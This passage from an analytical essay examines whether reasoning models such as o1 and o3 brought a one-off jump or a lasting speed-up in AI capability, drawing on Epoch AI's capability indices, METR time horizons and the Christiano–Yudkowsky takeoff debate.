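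It fitted eight curves to each measure, where *y* is capability and *t* is time:

| Curve | Formula | Kind of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | $a + bt$ | Constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and ordinary models | Level jump, slope change or both |
| Piecewise line | A single line, or one with a breakpoint | Change of rate at a date the data choose |
| Log-augmented line | $a + t(b + c\ln t)$ | Very gradual speed-up |
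| Quadratic | $a + bt + ct^2$ | Steady speed-up |
| Power law | $a + b(t + t_0)^p$, with $p > 1$ | Speed-up that depends on *p* |
| Exponential | $a + be^{ct}$ | Rate grows by a fixed percentage |
| Hyperbolic | $a + b/(t_0 - t)$ | Infinite capability at a finite date |

A flexible curve can fit past data well and predict badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions:

1. Fit each curve to the early part of a series. For the ECI, this first part ended in June 2024.
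2. Predict the later results and measure the errors over several horizons. Epoch AI chose six months as its main one in advance.
3. Add the next result to the data, fit the curves again and repeat.
4. Drop a single result or a block of results, to see whether a different curve would have come out best.

Epoch AI also reached the same broad conclusions with four versions of the data. One version used only record-setting models, and another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A third assigned each day the best score so far, and the fourth drew straight lines between records so that frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress.

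Three of the four measures showed strong evidence that progress sped up rather than following a single line from 2023 onward. Across those three, fitting separate trends to reasoning models and ordinary ones predicted best. In that fit, reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary ones. Several other accelerating curves also did well, so the study is stronger evidence that progress sped up than that it followed a particular curve.

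WeirdML was the exception, as a single line fitted its scores best, with no sign of a break. Epoch AI suggests this may be because the test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, conditions that developers have not trained for. The short record before reasoning models also makes a break hard to detect.

The three measures that sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. Progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard expected of an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from ECI scores with OpenAI's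 record of its internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as the time horizons based on OpenAI's record.

### The Combined Math Index

The Combined Math Index provides a long record of progress in mathematics, which AIME and FrontierMath lack. Epoch AI built it from results on individual questions instead of whole tests. The questions come from MATH level 5, the OTIS Mock AIME and all four FrontierMath tiers. The index also includes results from MathArena, a project that tests models on mathematics competitions.

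The index uses the formula given above, with an ability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each question. To fix the scale, Epoch AI took the questions that the most models had attempted, picked the one of middling difficulty, and gave it a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0. The computer then looked for the values that minimise

$$-\sum_{\text{correct}} \ln P_{ij} \;-\; \sum_{\text{wrong}} \ln(1 - P_{ij}) \;+\; \text{penalties}$$

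This measure, called cross-entropy, penalizes confident mistakes. If the formula gives a model a 90% chance of answering correctly, the penalty is 0.1 when the model is right and 2.3 when it is wrong.

The penalties discourage extreme values. Without them, a question that no model has solved would have infinite difficulty, which is the same problem a score of zero causes in log-odds. A question that every model above some ability solves and every model below it fails would have an infinite slope. Epoch AI set the penalties at 0.378 for slopes and 0.0001 for difficulties, so that 95% of the slopes were within a factor of ten of the median. It then rescaled the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, as on the ECI.

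Analyzing questions individually also reduces the effect of errors in the answer key. If strong models fail a question as often as weak ones do, its estimated slope is nearly flat and it has little effect on the models' estimated abilities. This was useful in April 2026 because Epoch AI didn't correct FrontierMath's answer key until two months later.

Because the index combines school competition problems with research-level ones, a model's score can keep rising after it solves nearly all AIME problems. The speed-up is therefore good evidence that reasoning models improved at mathematics by more than the last few points on an easy exam. The index is not independent of the ECI, which includes some of the same tests.

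### How much came from the jump and how much from the slope

Epoch AI repeated the comparison on the ECI in September 2026, using 10 record-setting non-reasoning models and 13 record-setting reasoning models. The trend line rises by 6.4 points a year for the non-reasoning models and 14.2 points a year for the reasoning models.

On the day OpenAI released o1-mini, the fitted line for ordinary models was at 132.6 and the one for reasoning models was at 137.3. This level jump of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the ordinary rate. It is smaller than o1's jump of 1.6 years because it compares the two lines on a single day, while o1's score also includes three months of progress at the faster rate.

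After that day, the gap between the lines grew by nearly 8 points a year, so within about seven months the steeper slope had added as much as the jump. By June 2026, the line for reasoning models had reached 162, while the line for ordinary models would have reached about 144 if it had continued. The 18-point lead equals almost three years of progress at the ordinary rate, and about three-quarters of it comes from the steeper slope.

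That calculation extends the trend line for ordinary models 15 months past its last model, and ordinary models may have improved faster than the line implies. Epoch AI counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, but some still answered without a long chain of thought. One of these, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Instruct, scored 143.8 in September 2025, when the extended line was at about 139. By then ordinary models could learn from reasoning models' text, so the two groups were no longer really separate.

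### Did the faster trend begin before o1?

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dates the speed-up to before any reasoning model was on sale. It covers 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which set a record on the ECI. Epoch AI fitted two line segments joined at a breakpoint, tried 5,000 dates for the breakpoint, and kept the date that gave the smallest errors.

The best-fitting date for the change in trend was April 8, 2024, five months before o1-preview's release. The rate of progress rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, and the 90% range for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, a trend with two segments scored better than a single line in 80% to 90% of cases, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised the extra parameters.

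If the date is right, reasoning models cannot have started the speed-up. But this method fits two segments that have to meet, so it cannot represent a sudden jump in scores. If scores do jump, the steeper segment has to start before the jump to reach the higher scores in time. Epoch AI's two separate lines, extended backward from September 2026, cross in early February 2024, which shows the size of this effect. A jump and a steeper slope that both began with o1-mini could therefore produce a break in early 2024 under this method.

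But ordinary models also improved quickly in 2024. The best score among them rose from 126.5 with Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to 137.6 with GPT-4.5 a year later. That is about 11 points a year, much closer to the rate for reasoning models than to 6 points a year. If this faster trend had already begun before o1, then o1 should be judged against it. The record rose at about 11.4 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At that rate, o1-mini's jump represents only about four months of progress and o1's about seven. However, that rate is measured over less than four months, starting at the end of the long stall after GPT-4, so some of the rise may have been catching up.

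METR's time horizons strengthen the case for an early start. These are the figures in Epoch AI's data:

| Model | Date | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 19 minutes |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 22 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new version | October 2024 | 30 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 minutes |
| Released o3 | April 2025 | 91 minutes |
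| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 137 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 minutes |

From GPT-4 to the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the time horizon doubled about every eight and a half months. o1-preview was almost exactly on that trend, and o1 was only about three months ahead of it. The October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model, came out six weeks after o1-preview and had a longer time horizon.

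From o1 to Claude Opus 4.5, the time horizon doubled about every four months. Extending this trend backward from o1 gives 14 minutes for June 2024 and 28 minutes for October. The two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in those months reached 19 and 30 minutes, so both were already on or above the faster trend. One possible reason is that Anthropic had begun using reinforcement learning on programming tasks before any company sold a model with long chains of thought.

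The argument is suggestive, but it depends on two models with wide error ranges. The June version's time horizon could be from 9 to 34 minutes. Epoch AI's method dates the break in METR's data to October 2024, after o1-preview, with a speed-up of 40%. The same kind of fit thus gives dates both before and after the release of the first reasoning model, so either date is weak evidence about the cause.

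METR's tasks are mostly programming, and o1's largest gains were in mathematics. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, o1's ECI lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet should have meant a time horizon almost six times as long, but o1's was only about twice as long. o1 therefore improved much more on the combined index than on longer programming tasks.

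### When sorting the models creates a jump

Another weakness of the reasoning split is that Epoch AI sorted the models into two groups after their scores were known, which can make a jump appear where none occurred.

Suppose all models follow a single trend that rises 10 points a year, and each lands 3 points above or below it by chance. If the models above the line are mostly in one group and those below it in the other, the two fitted lines will be about 6 points apart. An analyst would report a jump of seven months, although there was only one trend.

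Epoch AI grouped models by how they work rather than by their scores, but the two may be related. Developers had good reason to give the new training to their strongest models first and to assign their best researchers to it. If they did, the group without that training would lose the models most likely to lead it, and its scores would rise more slowly just as the other group's trend began.

Analysts can also choose where to divide the groups after seeing the data. In the older version of the index, GPT-3.5 scored 118.6 in March 2022, about 9 points above a record only seven weeks old. An analyst who split the models at GPT-3.5 would have found a larger leap than o1-mini's. The scores from 2022 are very uncertain, but they show that the record had moved in bursts before. Testing curves on later data protects against a lucky fit, but less well against a split chosen after seeing the results,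 because Epoch AI already knew how well reasoning models had done when it included the reasoning-model split among its candidates.

Comparing models built on the same foundation avoids most of the problem. The September data include four such pairs:

| Ordinary model | Reasoning model | Time between releases | Gain on the ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1, 139.7 | 25 days | 6.6 points |
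| Qwen3-235B Instruct, 139.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking, 144.8 | Same day | 5.7 points |
| Kimi K2, 140.6 | Kimi K2 Thinking, 146.1 | 4 months | 5.5 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, 135.2 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, 136.2 | 6 weeks | 1.0 point |

Three of the pairs gained at least 5.5 points, or roughly a year of progress at the ordinary rate. That is slightly more than the 4.7-point gap between the fitted lines. Sorting cannot explain these gains, so the level jump is probably real, but it includes the effect of longer answers because the index doesn't hold inference compute fixed. Google's pair suggests that the new training did not help every model equally.

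These pairs give no information about the slope, which contributed more to the lead by 2026 than the one-off jump did. The steeper slope could come from reasoning training, from fast growth in the computing power used for it, or from improvements that would have helped ordinary models too. Epoch AI notes that longer answers, heavier use of reinforcement learning and visible reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other, and records of the best scores cannot separate their effects.

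### The index in November 2026

The faster trend has continued for more than two years. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The previous record was 169, set by GPT-6 Astra.

Epoch AI's September line for reasoning models would have been at about 168 that day, so Claude Fable 5.2 was roughly 6 points above it, or five months ahead. That is at the edge of the 90% prediction interval, which reached 173.9. Epoch AI had also just changed how it calculates the index. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes the new method, which gives better-founded error ranges and moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about 1 point on average. A change of that size could move Claude Fable 5.2 into or out of the interval, and Bogaart and colleagues call its score "just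 one data point".

A similar false alarm may have occurred in the spring. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's Mythos model represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's own version of the index. The model was about on trend when its result was converted to Epoch AI's scale and compared with every company's models. Anthropic had been behind on that scale, so some of its apparent speed-up may have been catching up.

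Other evidence of a new speed-up comes from outside test scores. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it has historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guesses that AI's contribution to research accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace on the ECI doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, the record would be about 7 points above the September line within six months, so a few more releases should show whether Claude Fable 5.2 was an outlier or the start of a steeper trend.

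## What different continuity claims predicted

On Epoch AI's combined scale, reasoning models made a modest one-off jump and then improved about twice as fast as ordinary models. Whether that counts as continuous progress depends on the meaning of "continuous". People use the word for at least four claims:

- Test scores do not jump far above their past trends.
- A weaker version of each new ability comes before the strong one.
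- Progress follows smoothly from inputs such as computing and money.
- The yearly rate of progress stays the same.

Some of these continuity claims can be true while others are false. A score can jump even when a weaker system came first, and the yearly rate of progress can double without a jump on any single day.

The claims come mostly from a debate about takeoff, the period in which AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued for a gradual takeoff in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff speeds". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone unless people work out how to control it, answered the essay passage by passage in a published exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Neither man was writing about reasoning models, but their arguments imply something about how o1 and o3 should have looked.

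| Claim | If true | If false | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| No large jumps | Scores within a few years of a well-established trend | A robust jump of ten years or more | Mostly fits |
| Weaker version first | Models with middling scores well before the strong ones | From near zero to high scores in one step | Fits, but with gaps of only weeks or months |
| Progress follows inputs | Large gains come with large increases in computing | Large gains with little extra computing | Fits from o1 to o3, but not from GPT-4o to o1 |
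| Constant rate | Reasoning models improve as fast as ordinary ones did | A lasting speed-up | Does not fit |

### Jumps above a trend

AI Impacts wrote in 2018 that jumps of more than about ten years of progress are rare in technology, and that it had seen no convincing reason to expect more of them in AI. It said it would raise its estimate if there had been at least one substantial jump in recent AI progress, on a measure people had already been working to improve.

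o1 and o3 do not clearly provide that evidence. Nearly all the estimates above ten years come from trends that start near zero. People had worked longest on ARC-AGI, and o3-preview was only a few years ahead of the best systems they had built. Even on the ECI, which has no maximum score, o1's jump was well under ten years.

Christiano's version of the claim is about probabilities. In a November 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky thought that EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from about two hours of play, might refute Christiano's view. Christiano answered that giant jumps surprise him in fields where many people have been making slow, steady progress. He guessed that learning efficiency on the Atari test had already risen about fourfold in one year and twofold in the next, so another fourfold gain was not very surprising.

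He added that jumps are less likely when earlier progress was slow and when many people had already tried to improve the same measure. Even if DeepMind had tried hard to improve on this test and failed, he might have given a new project of similar size a 10–20% chance of big progress. A single jump is therefore only moderate evidence against his view.

By these standards, the FrontierMath result is weak evidence because the test was six weeks old. The gap between GPT-4o and o3-preview on ARC-AGI is less surprising than it looks, since OpenAI trained o3-preview, but not GPT-4o, on the puzzles. o1's AIME score is the hardest of the three results to reconcile with Christiano's expectations, because several companies were already competing on mathematics.

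Yudkowsky objected to using test points to measure jumps. He wanted to know how much more data or compute the old system would have needed to match the new one, and Christiano agreed that this was the natural starting point. The nearest equivalent for o1 is its compute-equivalent gain of about tenfold. Yudkowsky had suggested that a gain of three-, five- or tenfold might count as huge for EfficientZero, but at the pace of AI in 2024, a tenfold gain was less than two years of progress.

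The game of Go provides a comparison. In another 2021 exchange, published by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano estimated how far DeepMind's AlphaZero was ahead of earlier Go programs. It was about 3,200 Elo points above a 2012 program, and ratings had been rising by about 200 points a year, so about five years later it was

$$\frac{3200}{200} - 5 = 11 \text{ years ahead}$$

At least two of those years came from using more hardware during play, and he thought the ratings overstated the gap. His best guess was about ten years, which is more than the best-supported estimates for o1 and o3. He attributed the size of the jump to how little anyone had previously invested in Go.

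Christiano had first counted the gap in "stones", a unit of playing strength. Yudkowsky worried that someone could look back and choose a scale that makes any jump look predictable. The same worry applies to log-odds, which reduce o1's 28-year jump on AIME to less than three years. It also applies to the ECI, because Epoch AI built the index after o1 came out.

### Weaker versions and how early they came

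In "Takeoff speeds", Christiano argued that "merely very powerful" AI would change the world before incredibly powerful AI arrived. He expected the world economy to double over a full four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

Yudkowsky agreed that weaker versions would exist but denied that they would have proportionate effects. He pointed out that the Wright brothers built prototypes before their first aeroplane, but the prototypes didn't just fly a little more slowly. In hindsight, people can nearly always find an earlier system that seems to foreshadow the final one.

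o1 and o3 had weaker versions with proportionate scores. On ARC-AGI, o1-preview, o1 and o3-preview each scored higher than the last, all within 14 weeks. On AIME, the specialised version of Gemini came between GPT-4o and o1-preview. OpenAI's chart of o1 during training also shows a steady climb, although nobody outside the company could have used those early versions as a warning.

FrontierMath fits Yudkowsky's argument better. A weaker reasoning model, o1-preview, was already available when the best models solved only about 2% of the problems, but its score was almost no help in predicting o3-preview's result six weeks later.

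Christiano's prediction concerned AI that transforms the economy, so the short gaps don't refute it. But they do weaken the reassurance people sometimes draw from continuity. Someone who first saw o1-preview in September 2024 had about three months to prepare for o3-preview's scores.

### Progress that follows from its inputs

Christiano told Yudkowsky that models improve continuously as developers scale them up, and that jumps are easiest where little money has been invested before. The results within the o series fit this view well. o1's AIME score rose smoothly as OpenAI used more compute for training and for answering, and OpenAI increased both roughly tenfold again for o3. Ord's five-year estimate uses a similar idea, since he attributed much of o3-preview's score to spending that would later become affordable.

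The step from GPT-4o to o1 does not fit, because the tenfold gain that Ho and Berg estimated in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* took very little extra training compute. An Epoch AI essay cites Ege Erdil's estimate that DeepSeek spent only about $1 million on reinforcement learning for R1, while leading companies often spent tens of millions of dollars to pre-train a model.

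OpenAI also could not have achieved the same result by spending more on GPT-4o's answers. A forecaster who extended the curves for pre-training compute would not have predicted o1's score, because it depended on a different use of compute.

AI Impacts had considered a similar possibility and reasoned that if extra hardware brought outsized gains, developers should already be using a great deal of it. A jump would happen only if the opportunity for such gains appeared suddenly. AI Impacts knew of no reason to expect that without an earlier jump in something else, such as the discovery of a key algorithm.

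Reasoning models are a small example of this exception. Reinforcement learning made long answers worth paying for, and within months OpenAI was spending thousands of dollars per puzzle to run a model. This is the strongest argument that o1 broke with the past.

Ho and Berg support this view by comparing reasoning with earlier advances. On the tests they studied, they think reasoning plausibly brought a larger gain than the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. But they also consider the gain about as large as those from many earlier improvements made after pre-training, although those improvements helped with fewer kinds of task.

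If progress follows inputs, it should slow when growth in those inputs slows. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* points out that developers could increase the compute for reasoning training tenfold every few months only while it was a small part of their total training compute. At that pace it would catch up with the total within perhaps a year and then grow about fourfold a year, as the total does, so progress might slow too.

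The ECI showed no such slowdown by November 2026. Other inputs, including AI's own contribution to research, may have compensated. That kind of explanation is hard to test if forecasters can always add another input, so they need to name the inputs in advance.

### In what sense o1 continued earlier work

The Epoch AI essay that cites Erdil describes reasoning models as "continuous with prior innovations" in how AI companies divide their computing between developing models and serving users. In 2023, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson identified five ways to trade computing in training for computing in answering, including searching through possible answers and training small models to imitate large ones. Erdil later argued that such trade-offs should lead companies to divide their computing roughly equally between training and answering. According to the essay, reasoning models should follow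 the same pattern.

That could be true even if test scores leapt. The same essay predicts "a huge leap" in mathematical reasoning and compares the situation with the years just before AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. It supports the claim that methods and business models are continuous, but not the claim that scores stay near their trends.

Christiano distinguished innovations, which can jump but start small, from industries, which improve steadily because many people invest in them. In 2021, he thought deep learning was becoming an industry, with fewer big surprises and new ideas that increasingly improved performance no more than a modest increase in model size would. A tenfold gain from an inexpensive change in training is larger than that description suggests.

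Christiano said that a major AI application that came from a clever insight in a neglected field would seriously challenge his view. o1 does not fit that description, because it came from one of the best-funded AI companies and DeepSeek published a similar method a few months later. His expectation that important advances would come from the mainstream held up better than his expectation that they would be unsurprising.

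### A constant yearly rate

Christiano and AI Impacts both allow for progress to speed up. Christiano expects AI's output to double about once a year until AI does most of the research on improving itself, then in six months, then in three (Christiano and colleagues). AI Impacts writes that such a feedback loop would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step would be only a little faster than the last. Forecasters who extend a straight line, by contrast, assume a constant rate.

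This claim also fits the record worst, given the steeper slope on the ECI. Erdil had predicted that progress would accelerate in 2025, partly because reinforcement learning still used so little computing that developers could scale it up quickly.

The speed-up is compatible with Christiano's view but does not confirm his explanation. He expected acceleration mainly from AI taking over AI research, but the faster trend after o1 coincided with a new way of training and using models.

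### What people could have foreseen

The ingredients of o1 were already known. Users asked models to reason step by step, and reinforcement learning had produced programs that excelled at Go and the video game StarCraft II. According to Epoch AI, researchers had long suspected that reinforcement learning could also teach language models to reason, but nobody knew whether its success in games would carry over. Attempts to add Monte Carlo tree search, which explores the most promising sequences of steps, had brought only modest gains.

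Other groups were working on similar ideas. Greenblatt's program search for ARC-AGI came before o1, and Alibaba reported its AIME results with a learned checker in the month OpenAI announced o1. The general direction was therefore foreseeable, but past scores gave little indication of how large or how soon the gain would be. Simple extrapolations would have given these forecasts:

| Result | Trend extended | Forecast | Actual score |
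|---|---|---|---|
| o1 on AIME, September 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o | 13% | 74.4% |
| o3-preview on ARC-AGI, December 2024 | GPT-3 to GPT-4o | 6% | 75.7% |
| o3-preview on ARC-AGI, December 2024 | Best system of any kind, from 0% in 2019 | 56% | 75.7% |

The best-documented numerical forecasts concern a harder contest, the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at an IMO between 2022 and 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, identified by a set rule, in any of those years. Some other forecasts of a gold medal were much higher. One commenter gave 30%, and a prediction market stood at 58% before another commenter bet it down to 40%.

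Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) reports that experimental language models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six IMO problems in July 2025, just enough for gold. Christiano confirmed the outcome when the market resolved to yes.

He had worked out in advance how much credit each man should get. The score depends on the ratio of the probabilities that they gave to what happened:

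$$\log_2\frac{0.16}{0.08} = 1 \text{ bit if AI won gold} \qquad \log_2\frac{0.92}{0.84} \approx 0.13 \text{ bits if it did not}$$

The result therefore favored Yudkowsky by one bit, which means that someone who had trusted the two men equally would now give him twice Christiano's weight. Christiano later called that rule too strong for a forecast neither had thought much about. Yudkowsky also thought gold was unlikely, so the result shows only that he was less wrong than Christiano.

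The medal's bearing on continuity is less clear. Christiano wrote beforehand that a win might raise his probability of a hard (very sudden) takeoff from 30% to 50%. But he said it would be little evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in theorem proving and there was almost no trend to extend.

The medal did not require a sudden leap in 2025 either. Before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* described the baseline as high because of Google's AlphaProof system. Afterwards, Epoch AI judged that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any that AI had solved. Christiano had expected this kind of luck. He wrote that, with four contests to try, most of the chance of gold came from one of them happening to be easy.

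### From a test score to general ability

AIME favours reasoning models because a program can check every answer. Ho and Berg looked for tests where reasoning had helped little. Two clear examples are GeoBench, in which a model guesses where a photograph was taken, and Lech Mazur's test of creative fiction. They also cite a report that OpenAI found minimal improvement from GPT-4o to o1-preview in personal writing and editing.

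Easy checking does not explain every gain. Reasoning models did notably better on VPCT, which involves images, and o1 beat the ordinary model GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, which asks for creative, open-ended answers. Reasoning models gained more than 5 percentage points on most of the tests that Epoch AI runs, a broad improvement but far smaller than o1's 65-point gain on AIME. Test designers tend to choose questions with definite answers, so even an average across many tests probably overstates the gain on ordinary work.

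AI Impacts offers a way to check whether a jump matters beyond one test. If a new ability were important enough to transform the economy, some broader measure that people already tracked should jump too. For o1, the broader measures moved much less than AIME:

| Measure | o1's jump |
|---|---|
| AIME, raw points | 5 to 28 years, starting from GPT-4o |
| ECI, which combines many tests | 1.6 to 3.7 years |
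| METR's time horizon, mostly programming tasks | about 3 months |

The comparison is imperfect because the earlier trends cover different periods and the AIME figures depend on the choice of scale, but the gap between mathematics and longer programming tasks is wide.

Epoch AI expected this kind of gap to persist. Its essay predicted rapid progress on tasks that pre-training data cover well and that a program can check easily, with most paid work lagging behind. Its example is video editing, where instructions for the software are easy to find, but judging whether an edit is good takes a person's time. It gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2027 AI would be better than top mathematicians at proving theorems, while agents that can reliably operate a computer would arrive significantly later than good reasoning models.

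Models have since solved nearly all the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, so their mathematical ability has improved at least as quickly as the essay suggested. But leading models still fell short in Hong's trial of real work.

Even a real gain in general ability may not produce a proportionate economic gain. Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that a self-driving car that handles 99% of road situations is almost worthless, because someone still has to deal with the rest. On such tasks, a model could improve for years with little economic effect and then become valuable after one more small improvement. Test scores could therefore rise smoothly before a sudden change in the economy, or jump without causing one, as o1's did on AIME.
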